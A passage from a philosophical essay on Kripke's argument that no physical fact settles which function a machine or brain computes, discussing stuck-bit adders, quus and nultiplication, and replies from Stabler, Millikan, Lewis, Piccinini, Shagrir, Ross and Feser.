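| Sum | Intact adder | Adder with stuck bit | Ordinary addition | Modulo 16 | Modulo 8 |
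|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 + 4 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 7 + 5 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| 9 + 8 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 1 | 1 |

With the stuck bit, the adder gives the right answer modulo 8 for every pair of numbers it can take. If it is a device for addition modulo 8, then it was faulty before, when it gave 9 for 5 + 4, and the short circuit repaired it. A physicist could say exactly where the short circuit is and predict every future output, but the physical description doesn't include whether the short circuit damaged the adder or repaired it.

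Burgess adds that the relation has a third term, because an object's physical states can be matched to a program in different ways. We have been reading a high voltage as 1 and a low voltage as 0. If we reverse this, the intact adder gives 6 for 2 and 3, and in general gives one more than the sum, modulo 16.

Talking about "normal operation" instead of malfunction doesn't help because, as Ramos-Díaz points out, "normal" is ambiguous. It can mean that the device behaves as physical laws and its construction lead one to expect, and in that sense the adder with the short circuit is operating normally. It can also mean that the device is correctly following its rule, but then we need to know which rule that is. Buechner described the result as a circle, in which we can't tell which function a machine computes without idealising its behaviour, and can't idealise its behaviour without already knowing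 which function it computes. As with Jones, the conclusion is about what facts there are, though Buechner's description makes it sound like a problem about knowledge.

### The argument in steps

Applied to multiplication, the argument goes like this:

1. If running a program for multiplication is what makes someone's mental activity multiplying, some fact makes it true that the brain is running that program and not one for nultiplication.
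2. That fact must be a physical fact about the brain, because the brain has no designer or user whose intentions could settle the matter.
3. What the brain actually does fits both programs equally well.
4. What the brain would do if it didn't malfunction could settle the matter only if malfunctioning were a physical property of the brain.
5. Malfunctioning isn't a physical property of the brain, because the brain can malfunction only relative to a program.
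6. Therefore no physical fact makes it true that the brain is running a program for multiplication and not one for nultiplication.
7. Therefore running a program for multiplication isn't what makes the activity multiplying.

The argument needs only two competing programs for each activity. It doesn't assume Putnam and Searle's later claim that we can interpret almost any object as running almost any program, and Ramos-Díaz is willing to suppose that computationalists have answered that claim. Feser (2012) argues in *Kripke contra computationalism* that it also doesn't require any particular solution to the puzzle about Jones, and this seems right. Someone might believe that when Jones means addition, he is in a state of its own kind, not made up of physical facts, and still accept that a calculator has no such state.

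Lines 3 to 5 cover what the brain actually does and what it would do if it didn't malfunction. Line 6 follows only if no other physical fact could settle the matter. A computationalist might appeal to what the brain or machine would do after certain physical changes, such as a longer conductor or more memory, specified without mentioning correct operation. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that the standard account of computing a function can escape Kripke's circle. The step to line 6 seems the most promising place to attack the argument, since the adder makes line 5 hard to deny.

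We could also identify the machine's function with everything it actually does, including what we call its faults. This would give it a definite function without mentioning anyone's purposes, but it would also mean that the machine never makes a mistake. The four-bit adder has only 256 pairs of inputs, so we could list its output for each pair and say that it computes exactly that list. When the bit sticks, the adder would then be computing a different list correctly. The same would go for Smith, who forgets to carry. Computationalists who want to explain how people reason, including how they get things wrong, can't accept this account.

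### Designers, gods and evolution

When we think about ordinary machines, we don't usually notice the problem, because we know or assume that somebody designed them. Kripke asked his audience to imagine instead an object that had just fallen from the sky. Ramos-Díaz mentions another of Kripke's examples, in which a device appears in front of two designers. They may disagree about what it computes, and nothing in its physical make-up will show that either is wrong.

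No human designed the human brain, since a human designer would already need to have a brain. Kripke remarked that functionalists generally wouldn't want to say that a god designed it. Burgess adds that a divine designer wouldn't help us anyway, unless the designer had revealed which program the brain was supposed to run. But this replaces the question of whether there is a fact with the question of whether we know it. If a god had intended the brain to multiply, that intention could determine what the brain was supposed to do even if nobody ever found out.

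A better objection, from Feser, is that if a god's intentions determined what our brains were computing, the meaning of our thoughts would be in the god's mind and not in ours. Our thoughts would then have only derived meaning, like the knot in the handkerchief, which isn't what computationalists were trying to show.

Burgess thinks evolution can't take the place of a designer, because it has no purposes. Some philosophers of biology disagree and hold that a heart is for pumping blood if hearts exist today because earlier ones pumped blood. On their view, a heart can malfunction even though nobody designed it. Feser reports Buechner's more specific argument that for any program natural selection might have given us, another would have been just as good for survival. This is convincing for multiplication and nultiplication, since no animal's life has ever depended on multiplying numbers greater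 than N. It is less convincing for programs that differ on small numbers. If an animal needed to tell nine predators from one, a brain that added modulo 8 could get it killed. So evolution may exclude many competing programs, but not those that differ only in cases that never arise.

### Ordinary computers

Kripke's talks applied the argument to human mental states, and Buechner's 2018 paper extended it to desktop computers. The standard view in computer science textbooks is that a computer is a physical machine that performs physical computations. Buechner argues that Kripke's argument threatens this definition. Each step of a machine's operation may be normal if it is computing one function and a breakdown if it is computing another, so the number of functions to consider grows as it runs. Buechner concludes that unless someone solves this problem, we may never know what computers are.

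That seems too pessimistic. Even if Kripke's argument is right, people's intentions could determine which program a machine is running, and computers have designers and users. Buechner asks which users get to decide and how competent they have to be, but doesn't try to answer. If the designer of the four-bit adder meant it for ordinary addition and a customer buys it for addition modulo 16, it isn't obvious whether 1 is the wrong answer for 9 + 8. But people disagree about what to count as a weed without doubting that there are weeds. Ramos-Díaz concludes, more moderately and more plausibly, that physical computation is possible but that which mathematical function a machine computes isn't entirely independent of minds.

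Even the moderate conclusion is a problem for anyone who thinks a computer could understand something just by running the right program. If which program the computer is running depends on what its designers or users intended, then whether it understands also depends on what they intended. This dependence is not a problem for an ordinary calculator, because nobody has to believe that it grasps what addition is.

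### Lewis's causal roles and the objection about pain

Kripke believed that his argument, with suitable changes, would also refute other kinds of functionalism, including David Lewis's. Burgess doesn't see how. The argument depends on the gap between an abstract program and the imperfect object that implements it, but Lewis's theory doesn't involve a program. It defines pain as the state that typically has certain causes and effects. Someone who occasionally feels pain without wincing still has a state that typically causes wincing. We don't need an ideal machine to explain what "typically" means, since it may just mean "most of the time".

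Burgess leaves this question open. Lewis may have a similar problem with some mental states, but for a different reason. If meaning addition by "plus" is the state that typically causes people to give the sum, Lewis has to distinguish it from meaning a function like quus, which differs from addition only for enormous numbers. Kripke raised this difficulty about Jones's dispositions, and it doesn't depend on machines malfunctioning. The argument about malfunction therefore applies most directly to theories that say the brain runs a particular program, such as Putnam's machine-state functionalism and Fodor's language of thought.

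Kripke had a separate objection to functionalism about pain. In the Austrian lecture he compared getting a sensation out of a functional role to getting water out of a stone, but he didn't elaborate because he thought the point was familiar. His best-known argument about pain, from his 1970 Princeton lectures *Naming and Necessity*, is directed at the identity theory. Levine (1983) explains that, on Kripke's view, if pain is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, then it is necessarily so, just as heat is necessarily the motion of molecules if it is the motion of molecules at all. Yet it seems that C-fibres could fire without any pain, and that there could be pain without C-fibres. It may also seem that there could be heat without moving molecules, but Kripke could reply that we are confusing heat with something else that causes the sensation of heat. This reply doesn't work for pain,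 because whatever feels like pain is pain. In unpublished lectures in 1979 he gave another argument, about deaf people who don't know what it is like to hear. Renero (2023), in *Kripke's knowledge argument against materialism*, describes it as a precursor of a more famous argument by the philosopher Frank Jackson. These arguments concern sensation, so even if they succeed, they don't show that a machine without sensations couldn't understand what "plus" means.

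Burgess tries to extend the objection about pain to belief and meaning. Functionalists define mental states partly by their relations to one another, so if they can't account for feelings, Burgess argues, they can't account for anything defined in relation to feelings either. For example, people filling in a long customs form in a language they don't understand tend to become distressed. If this tendency is part of not understanding a language, then a functionalist who can't explain distress can't fully explain understanding. But a functionalist could leave distress to a different kind of explanation and still give a functional account of how understanding is related to it. Burgess notes that many defenders of Lewis's approach now apply it only to some mental states, and emphasise examples like belief instead of pain.

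## What could settle which function a machine computes

Kripke's argument would fail if some physical fact beyond a machine's actual behavior made it an adder rather than a machine that computes some rival function. Computationalists have proposed several such facts. None excludes every rival, but the machine's history excludes some and the naturalness of addition excludes others, so the best reply to Kripke combines the two.

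### Opening the machine

When Feser wrote about Kripke's argument, several readers commented that we can settle which function a machine computes by opening it, as an engineer would. One of them, a former programmer, agreed that inputs and outputs are ambiguous but insisted that logic gates are not, and that we could therefore tell whether a calculator found on an alien planet was for addition or for quus.

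Looking inside the machine rules out many functions. Suppose someone has tested the four-bit adder only with numbers below 6. A device that gives the sum for those numbers, and 5 whenever either number is 6 or more, would have passed every test. But that device needs a part that detects numbers from 6 upwards, and an ordinary adder has no such part. It has four similar stages, one for each column. Each stage takes in one bit from each number and the carry from the column to its right, and sends out one bit of the answer and a new carry. Anyone who traces the connections can work out, without running the adder, that it will give 13 for 6 and 7.

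Inspection also distinguishes the adder from a memory chip that stores the answers to all 256 possible questions, although the two always give the same output. Psychologists care about this kind of difference, such as whether a child remembers that 7 + 5 is 12 or counts on her fingers.

Tracing the connections doesn't show which of the adder's outputs are mistakes, though. The carry from the fourth stage isn't connected to anything, perhaps because somebody forgot to connect it or perhaps because somebody wanted addition modulo 16. The circuit is the same either way. Another of Feser's readers had a Texas Instruments calculator that displays "Error" for very large sums. This could be a failure to add or the correct output for a slightly different operation. Even a part that burns out may be working as intended, as a fuse does when it breaks an overloaded circuit.

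The former programmer was also wrong about logic gates. *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* (Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, 2024) describes a gate that outputs a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. If a high voltage means 1 and a low one means 0, the gate computes "and", because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If we swap the meanings, the same gate computes "or", because the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0. Piccinini has replied that swapping labels doesn't change how a system works or what it can do. That is true, and may be all we need to explain how a circuit behaves. But anyone who thinks that a brain understands the word "and" because it contains such gates has to explain why it doesn't understand "or" instead.

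The philosopher David Chalmers's more demanding account of implementation appeals to a system's causal structure. He used it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) against Putnam's claim that ordinary objects run every program of a certain kind. Ramos-Díaz denies that it solves Kripke's problem. The adder example suggests why, since a device for ordinary addition that overflows and a device for addition modulo 16 can have exactly the same causal structure.

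### Working normally for long enough

Many of Kripke's rival functions differ from the usual ones only on numbers too large for the machine, so it is natural to ask what the machine would do if it could go on for longer. Edward Stabler, a computer scientist who attended one of Kripke's talks, built this idea into a definition. According to Stabler, as Ramos-Díaz quotes the definition, a physical system computes a function f if and only if:

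1. there is a way of matching sequences of the system's input states to the numbers that f applies to, and sequences of its output states to the values of f; and
2. physical laws guarantee that, in certain circumstances, and if the system satisfied conditions of normal operation for long enough, going through the input states for a number would lead it through the output states for f of that number.

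In *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, Stabler said that "a very minor and natural elaboration" of the standard account was enough to avoid circularity. The elaboration appears to be the condition about operating normally for long enough.

Stabler's example was a conductor that sends out as many pulses as it receives. A conductor that corrodes away after a billion pulses will never carry two billion, but it would send out two billion if it received them and the metal lasted long enough. On Stabler's definition, it therefore computes the identity function even for numbers too large for it to handle before it corrodes. This seems a reasonable description of a machine that wears out.

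Buechner replies, and Ramos-Díaz agrees, that the definition is still circular. If the conductor that lets through at most ten pulses is a device for quidentity, then it is operating normally when it sends out nothing for eleven pulses. So saying that it would compute identity if it operated normally just means that it would compute identity if it operated as an identity device should.

Stabler could avoid this by listing the conditions in purely physical terms, for example that the copper is uncorroded and the temperature is between 0 and 40 degrees. That list mentions no function, so the definition isn't circular. But a short conductor that meets these conditions still sends out nothing for eleven pulses. To get the identity function, we have to add the condition that the conductor is longer or thicker than it really is. Physical laws determine what would happen under either list, but nothing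 about the conductor makes one list the right one. Buechner's objection is therefore a little too strong, since Stabler can describe the conditions without mentioning a function, but Stabler still needs a reason to choose those conditions.

The adder raises the same difficulty. If we added enough identical stages to its left-hand end, it would give the ordinary sum for any pair of numbers we chose. But an adder of any length still drops the last carry, so one with five stages adds modulo 32 and one with six adds modulo 64. The longer adders are also different machines, so what they do doesn't show whether the four-stage one was computing ordinary addition or addition modulo 16.

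Some philosophers would reply that Buechner asks for too much. *Computational Implementation* (2016) takes the relation between a physical system and its computation as basic, on the grounds that most philosophically interesting concepts resist non-circular definition. That is a fair point about definitions, since games and chairs exist even though nobody has a non-circular definition of "game" or "chair" that satisfies everyone. But Kripke's argument is about what makes it true that the machine runs one program and not another. A computationalist who answers that this is a basic fact about the machine has adopted something very like the suggestion, which Kripke called desperate, that Jones's meaning addition is a state of its own kind.

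### What the makers intended

For most machines, the makers' intentions seem to settle which function the machine computes. Ramos-Díaz imagines a planet where people treat quidentity as the ordinary function and judge the ten-pulse conductor an excellent device for computing it. If the maker's intention counts, they may well be wrong, like museum visitors who take a chamber pot for a soup tureen. Moving the pot to a museum doesn't change its history.

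Appealing to the designers' intentions doesn't help with brains, which had no designer, and it may not even settle which function a machine computes, because designers have brains too. If their intentions are physical states, Ramos-Díaz argues, there is as much doubt about which function they intended as about which function the machine computes. Appealing to someone else's intentions to settle theirs only puts off the problem. Ramos-Díaz concludes that the regress has to stop with a human mind that isn't purely physical. A computationalist will look for some other way to stop it, but can't use designers to explain how anything comes to compute one definite function in the first place, because designers' intentions can make a machine's function only as definite as the intentions themselves are.

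A trained network is a less clear case, because people had intentions about it but didn't write its program. Suppose some engineers want a network that adds. They give it thousands of sums with numbers below 57, and after each attempt an algorithm slightly adjusts the connection strengths to reduce the error. Nobody decides what any particular connection should do. By the end of training, the network answers all of these sums correctly, but when somebody tries 68 + 57, it answers 5.

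The engineers' intention makes this a wrong answer. They wanted a network that adds, and they haven't got one. The same is true of a pocket calculator with a fault. They can compare the network's final answers with what they wanted, but they didn't plan the steps between the question and the answer, so their intention doesn't cover those steps. In the four-bit adder, if a carry goes missing between the second and third stages, we know that this is a fault because somebody put a wire there to carry it. In the network, a connection that seems to do nothing useful might be damaged, irrelevant, or part of a method that the engineers never thought of.

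The engineers' intention can also conflict with the training. Suppose the list of answers had a misprint that gave 13 for 7 + 5, and the network learned to answer 13. The engineers wanted the sum, which is 12, but the algorithm strengthened whatever connections led to 13, and the network would have scored worse if it had answered 12. So if training gives a network a function independent of what its makers intended, we need to explain how a process without intentions can do that.

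### Hoverflies and quoverflies

Natural selection may be such a process, if some philosophers of biology are right that hearts are for pumping blood. Hearts also make noise, but the noise doesn't help explain why hearts still exist, so it isn't what they are for. The American philosopher Ruth Millikan used this idea against Kripke in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990). She argued that meaning to follow a rule is having a certain purpose, and that the most basic purposes are biological.

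Millikan's example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one place and darts after any female that passes. He sets off in a straight line to intercept her rather than steering towards her. The biologists Collett and Land worked out how he does it. He starts with the angle between her image and the centre of his retina, subtracts a tenth of the image's speed in degrees per second, and turns by the result plus or minus 180 degrees. If the image is at 60 degrees and moving at 100 degrees per second, he turns 130 degrees. He does the same for dried peas and flying blocks of wood.

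Suppose no passing female's image has ever moved at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. Then the flies' successes also fit what Millikan calls the quoverfly rule, which differs from the original rule only in that the fly does nothing if the speed is in that range. Millikan denies that the fly has the purpose of following the quoverfly rule. The fly's ancestors caught females because they turned at the right angle, and the exception played no part. Similarly, a red coat with a fur lining keeps its owner warm because of the fur, and adding that the coat is red doesn't improve the explanation.

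The account also allows for mistakes. Suppose that, because of the way their eyes work, all male hoverflies are blind to images moving at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. They are then disposed to follow the quoverfly rule. Millikan says that they still have the purpose of following the original rule and fail to do so in this range, because staying at rest when images moved at those speeds never helped their ancestors to reproduce. A blind male has the same purpose and never achieves it. If the wind blows a fly round to the correct angle, he does what the rule requires only by accident. Kripke had asked for a difference between what someone is disposed to do and what they ought to do, and Millikan's theory provides one without mentioning anybody's intentions.

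People don't inherit the rule for addition, so Millikan also has to explain learned purposes. A rat that becomes ill soon after eating soap will afterwards avoid anything that tastes of soap. It inherits a general rule to avoid tastes that came before an illness, and that rule together with the bad experience gives it a new purpose, avoiding soap, which perhaps no other rat has ever had. The rat has this purpose even if the soap was harmless and an infection caused the illness. In that case, avoiding soap still follows from the inherited rule but does not serve the further purpose of avoiding poison.

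The network that learned 13 from a misprint is much like the rat. If Millikan's account applies to networks, answering 13 serves the purpose that training gave the network, which is to match the list, but not the further purpose that the list was meant to serve. The account would also explain how a badly trained network could have the function of adding even if it had never been able to add. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* describes devices that can't perform their functions because whatever produced them was working in abnormal conditions. A training algorithm may not be enough like natural selection for any of this to apply, but it does keep some connections and change others because of their effects.

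Millikan agrees that the two rules fit the record equally well but thinks only one explains it, so Buechner's point about rival programs with equal survival value doesn't quite answer her. A course handout on MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) applies her point to arithmetic: following the rule for quus doesn't explain why our predecessors survived.

But they may not have survived because they followed the rule for addition. We can explain why a male hoverfly's ancestors caught females by saying only that they turned correctly at the speeds they met. They never met a speed of 505 degrees per second, so what they would have done at that speed adds nothing to the explanation. If we leave out everything the explanation doesn't need, as Millikan does with the red coat, we get a rule that doesn't cover such speeds. Millikan could reply that a rule with a gap in it is more complicated than a rule without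 one. That may be so, but then we are choosing the rule by its simplicity rather than by natural selection. Millikan more or less accepts this, conceding that the argument assumes an objective difference between natural properties and artificial ones such as being grue.

Selected functions therefore solve the half of Kripke's problem that concerns malfunction. There may be no fact about whether Kripke's object from the sky is broken, but brains have a history, and because of it, forgetting to carry can count as a mistake. That history alone can't settle whether a brain computes multiplication or nultiplication.

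### A circuit with three descriptions

Piccinini's theory of computation also relies on functions of this general kind. He holds that a computer is a mechanism whose function is to compute, so it can do this well or badly. To find out what it computes, we look at how its parts work and how it is connected to its immediate surroundings. For a nervous system, those surroundings extend only to the sense organs and muscles.

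Fresco and colleagues test the theory with a circuit that Shagrir first described in 2001. Its two inputs and one output can each be low, medium or high, and the output controls a robotic arm. A low output leaves the arm more or less still, a medium one raises it to between 45 and 90 degrees, and a high one raises it further. We can describe the circuit as working with three values, or group two of the ranges and treat it as working with 0 and 1.

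| Inputs | Output | Medium counted as 1 | Medium counted as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| Low, medium | Medium | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| Low, high | Medium | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| Medium, medium | Medium | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| Medium, high | Medium | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The circuit computes "or" if medium counts as 1, and "and" if medium counts as 0. High is 1 and low is 0 in both cases, so the difference doesn't come from swapping the labels. It doesn't come from enormous numbers or broken parts either, since the table covers every combination of inputs and the circuit is working perfectly.

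Piccinini argues that computing systems usually perform their maximal task, the one that uses all the differences between their inputs and outputs. On this view, the circuit computes the function with three values. Fresco and colleagues are sceptical, because engineers don't always use everything a component can do. They propose looking instead at what the whole system is for. The arm might, for example, lift a barrier at a car park. If cars can pass as soon as the arm is above 45 degrees, the circuit is there to compute "or". If they can pass only when it is above 90 degrees, the circuit is there to compute "and".

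This seems right for the barrier. It also means that two physically identical circuits can compute different functions because of what lies at the far end of the arm, so a computationalist who accepts it can no longer say that what a brain computes depends only on the brain. Few would mind much, since Millikan's purposes depend on the history of a species and not only on the individual. Shagrir, by contrast, doubts that purposes are what make something a computer, and holds that a physical system computes partly because its states represent things. Many computationalists wanted computation to explain how anything comes to represent something else, and Shagrir's view may seem to rule that out. He sees very little evidence that computation plays this role, and thinks his view would be consistent with it even if it did.

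### Is addition more natural than quus?

Millikan's theory assumed that some properties are objectively more natural than others. David Lewis gave the best-known defence of this assumption. In one example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, being electrically charged seems more natural than being electrically charged and not part of a fish. Addition likewise seems more natural than quus.

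Putnam argued that almost any consistent theory comes out true if we are free to interpret its words as we like. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) replied that we aren't entirely free, because some things are better candidates than others for a word to refer to. His example was a cat called Bruce. A few steps behind Bruce there is always a cat-shaped chunk of matter, made of whatever happens to be there at the time. Nobody who uses the name "Bruce" is talking about the chunk. The cat has an edge where the density and chemistry suddenly change, and the chunk doesn't. This difference would exist even if nobody had ever thought about either of them.

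Lewis treated quus, which he called quaddition, similarly. The naive answer to Kripke is that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get large, and quadding means doing something different. Lewis thought this was correct, provided we can make sense of "the same way". He held that instances of adding are more alike than instances of quadding, which is "worse by a disjunction" because its definition needs an "or". Someone whose brain states fit both functions equally well therefore intends to add. Lewis allowed that someone could intend to quadd, for example by deciding to take it up to tease philosophers, but they would have to go out of their way.

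Lewis's appeal to natural properties is a better answer than the appeal to simplicity that Kripke had already rejected. Burgess reports that Kripke complained that nobody had worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and that a human measure would itself need interpreting. The second complaint doesn't apply to Lewis, whose natural properties don't depend on human standards. Burgess compares Lewis's view with cutting a diamond. The cutter taps a small part of the surface, not very accurately, and the stone splits along one of its natural planes. In the same way, a few imperfect sums might be enough to pick out addition, because no other natural function is close to it. In a 2016 talk, with Kripke as commentator, Burgess said he could respond to this only with an "incredulous stare", and asked whether Kripke had a more substantive answer.

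Burgess's unease is understandable, even though a stare isn't an argument. Lewis's clearest examples of natural properties, such as having unit charge, come from physics. Physicists have a reason to treat charge as basic, because it appears in their laws. It is much less clear what would make one arithmetical function more natural than another. If we start from addition, defining quus takes an extra disjunction, but every definition takes some terms as basic, and physics doesn't determine which terms those should be in arithmetic. Still, most people who think about the two functions will find it very hard to believe that the difference between them is only a matter of taste.

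Even if Lewis is right, naturalness can't always settle which function a machine computes. When the short circuit fixes the adder's leftmost bit at 0, the adder's outputs fit addition modulo 8 perfectly. Addition modulo 8 is no less natural than addition modulo 16, so naturalness and fit alone would imply that the adder has become a different device in perfect working order. It counts as broken because of its history, since somebody made it to give four-bit answers. A brain's history could likewise settle what counts as a malfunction in the brain. Lewis's theory can help with the cases that history can't decide because nothing ever depended on them. A clear example is the choice between multiplication and nultiplication, since nultiplication is a version of multiplication with an arbitrary limit.

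A computationalist who accepts both Millikan's functions and Lewis's natural properties therefore has a serious reply to Kripke. If facts about a brain's evolution count as physical, the computationalist can reject line 5 of the argument, the claim that malfunctioning is never a physical fact about a brain. But this reply requires believing in natural functions, which many philosophers would find as hard to accept as the indeterminacy it removes.

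### Living with some indeterminacy

A better reply might be to admit that there is no fact about whether a brain multiplies or nultiplies, and to deny that this matters. Shagrir holds that scientists can discover what a system computes even if computation isn't objective in the strongest sense. On this view, when two functions agree in every case a brain could ever handle, we can say that the brain computes either of them.

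Ramos-Díaz thinks this leads to a contradiction. If the conductor computed identity, the correct output for eleven pulses would be eleven, and if it computed quidentity, the correct output would be none. Both can't be correct. But the contradiction arises only if computing a function means that the function fixes the machine's correct output for every number. Someone who accepts indeterminacy can say instead that the conductor agrees with both functions on the inputs it can handle, just as the railway line from London to Doncaster is part of the routes to both Leeds and Edinburgh, which divide later.

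This is probably enough to explain how people calculate. A psychologist might want to know why it takes longer to multiply 13 by 14 than 3 by 4, or why people lose track of what they are carrying. The answer will involve steps, their order and the limits of memory. It will be the same whether we say the brain is running a program for multiplication or one for nultiplication, because the two differ only for numbers so large that nobody will ever have to multiply them. The psychologist can put up with indeterminacy about cases that never arise, but in cases that do, there has to be a difference between making a mistake, as Smith does by forgetting to carry, and correctly following some other method.

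Ramos-Díaz also argues that anyone who denies that logical and mathematical rules exist at all has to reason their way to that conclusion, and reasoning means following rules of logic. This objection has less force against someone who says only that physical facts don't always determine a single rule. Ramos-Díaz points out that logical words have odd rivals too, such as "qunjunction" in place of conjunction. But if the rivals agree in every case anyone will ever consider, an ordinary argument is equally good whichever one the speaker is using.

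The tolerant reply can't easily explain how people think about all numbers at once. Anyone who has solved a quadratic equation by factorising has relied on the principle that the product of two numbers is 0 only if one of them is 0. This is true of multiplication but false of nultiplication, which gives 0 for N times N. If there is no fact about which of the two Jones means by "times", there is no fact about whether she is right to believe the principle. She might say that believing it shows she means multiplication, but Kripke's sceptic will ask whether by "numbers" she meant only those below N. The same problem then arises for "numbers", unless Lewis is right that some meanings are more natural than others. A computationalist who says that meaning multiplication consists in running a program has to solve this problem, though a psychologist studying mental arithmetic can ignore it.

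## Whether human thought is more determinate than a machine's

If no physical fact settles whether a calculator adds, the same problem arises for people, because brains are physical objects too. Anyone who accepts this can say either that people are in the same position as calculators or that thought isn't wholly physical. Only the second view would give people something that machines lack.

### Ross on squaring and modus ponens

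James Ross took the second option. Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, argued like this:

1. Some thinking is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate.
3. Therefore some thinking is not a physical process, or at least not wholly one.

A piece of thinking is "determinate", in the sense used here, if there is a fact about which function or pattern of inference, and no other, it is an instance of. This is a separate matter from whether causes fix their effects.

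Someone who adds 12 and 4 gets 16, which is also the square of 4, but she hasn't squared anything. Ross held that to square 4, she must do something that would give the square of any other number put in its place, including numbers too long to say in a lifetime. He thought the same was true of reasoning. Modus ponens is the pattern "if p then q; p; therefore q", and it is valid because no argument of that pattern leads from truths to a falsehood. If it is unsettled whether someone is following this pattern or another that sometimes goes wrong, Ross thought, then her reasoning isn't valid at all. So the whole function has to be present in the single case. The list of inputs and outputs only follows from the function, and Ross compared that list to the tail of a comet. A person can show that she is adding even by making a mistake, since adding wrongly is different from guessing.

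Ross supported the second premise with functions like quus. One of his examples gives the sum for 10^40 years and the sum plus one after that, by which time the universe will probably have ended. He added that even infinitely many outputs wouldn't settle which function a machine computes. A machine that had given the right sum for every pair of even numbers might still have given wrong sums for odd ones, and no machine can do both what it does and everything it might have done instead.

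Kripke concluded that there is no fact about whether the machine adds. Ross thought there is a fact, and that the machine doesn't add. He argued that if nothing makes the process addition rather than some rival function, it is neither. On his view the machine only simulates addition, though the simulation can still be useful, as a flight simulator is for training pilots.

### Can anyone deny that people add?

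A critic could reject the first premise by saying that people don't really add either, but only do something close enough, just as a door can be close enough to a perfect rectangle. Ross called the drawbacks of this reply "astronomical", and *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (Feser, 2013) lists four. First, it is wildly implausible that nobody has ever added two numbers. Second, the reply is hard to reconcile with the existence of mathematics and logic, on which the natural sciences depend. Third, if people only ever approximate valid reasoning, none of their arguments is valid, including the critic's. Fourth, the critic has to know what adding is in order to deny that people do it, and so must have had a definite thought about addition, which the critic claims is impossible.

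How much this proves depends on what the critic denies. A mild critic might say that Jones's thinking settles every sum anyone could do and leaves open only larger ones. Such a critic can accept ordinary arguments as valid. For example, "if it is raining, the match is off; it is raining; so the match is off" can't have true premises and a false conclusion, whatever Jones would conclude from premises a trillion words long. Ross admitted in a footnote that every valid argument is also an instance of invalid patterns, such as "P, therefore C", and required only that it also determinately have some valid pattern.

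Peter Dillard made a related point in *Ross revisited* (2014). He argued that whether one sentence follows from others in a formal language has nothing to do with human thinking. Feser replied in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought* (2017) that the worry is about people. It may be a fact that modus ponens is valid, but if thought is indeterminate, there is no fact about whether anybody's thinking conforms to it. This reply is weak against the mild critic, because Jones's thinking does conform to modus ponens in every case she will ever meet.

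The last of the four problems is harder for the mild critic to avoid. To say that Jones's thinking doesn't settle the answers to enormous sums, the critic has to think about such sums and mean addition when describing what Jones fails to settle. If the critic's own word "addition" is equally unsettled for those sums, it isn't clear what the critic has said. Ross's best evidence is therefore people's ability to think about all numbers at once, rather than their ability to do sums. That ability was also the hardest case for the tolerant reply to Kripke.

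Still, thinking about something definite might not require a definite thought. The philosopher Robert Pasnau accused the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas of confusing what a thought is about with what the thought is like. A thought about a red sports car, for example, isn't red. Feser defends both Aquinas and Ross by saying that they make two separate claims. Ross's are that addition is determinate and that thinking about addition is determinate too. This clears Ross of the fallacy, but the second claim then needs its own support, which has to come from the argument that denying it is self-defeating.

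### Mitosis and schmitosis

Dillard had already attacked Ross's second premise in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011). According to Feser, Dillard objected that examples like quus show at most that we can't tell from the physical evidence which function someone is thinking with, not that there is no physical fact about it. Similarly, a detective with two suspects and too few clues shouldn't conclude that neither of them did it.

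Feser answered that Ross and Kripke were talking about all the facts, not just the known ones. Kripke had said that even an omniscient God couldn't find the fact that makes Jones mean plus. Similarly, when a geometry teacher says there are no perfect circles in the material world, it would be absurd to reply that there may be one we haven't found.

Feser is right about what Ross intended, but much of Ross's case is about outputs, which are only some of the physical facts. Dillard illustrated this in a later paper with an example from biology. In mitosis, a cell nucleus divides into two nuclei with the same chromosomes. Dillard invented "schmitosis", which is the same as mitosis up to some enormous number of divisions and then produces entirely different chromosomes. Every division so far fits both descriptions. Yet cells do undergo mitosis, and nobody infers that they are partly immaterial.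 Dillard suggested that thinking might likewise be physical even if lower-level physical facts don't reveal which kind of thinking it is.

Feser replied that the cases aren't parallel, because thoughts have content and cell division doesn't. Ross can't rely on this reply alone, since his second premise covers every physical process, and he wrote that a cell or an enzyme fits rival structures equally well once we ignore what it is made of. The cases still differ in that a biologist who calls a division mitosis describes what the chromosomes are doing now, while anyone who says that Jones is adding also implies which answers would be right for sums she will never reach. So Dillard's example shows that a process can fit a rival description without being indeterminate, which is a point against Ross's way of arguing. It doesn't show how a physical process could settle what the right answers are.

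The philosopher Brian Leftow suggested that the missing information might be in the brain's surroundings. Feser answered that a brain together with its environment is like a bigger machine, and that Kripke's question about malfunction applies to a machine of any size.

### The parity reply

Even if Ross's second premise is true, it is as true of Jones's neurons as of a calculator's circuits, since both are finite and both break down. An argument that applies equally to brains and computers can't show that machines lack something people have. Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, argues that every human being finds some numbers too large to take in, so the difficulty about finitude affects expert mathematicians as much as anyone else.

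Ross escapes the parity reply because he bases his distinction between people and machines on the first premise. He was sure that people add and that what goes on in a calculator is entirely physical. But a surgeon who opened Jones's skull would also find only physical processes, which by the second premise fit rival functions equally well. If we can't conclude from this that Jones doesn't add, we can't conclude from a computer's wiring that the computer doesn't add. Ross needs a further reason to think that the immaterial part of thought accompanies brains and not computers.

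Drawing on Aristotle, Feser distinguishes humans from machines by arguing that a living thing has its functions by nature, whereas a computer is an artefact and gets its functions from outside. That may be right, but it is a separate claim about artefacts, and examples like quus don't support it.

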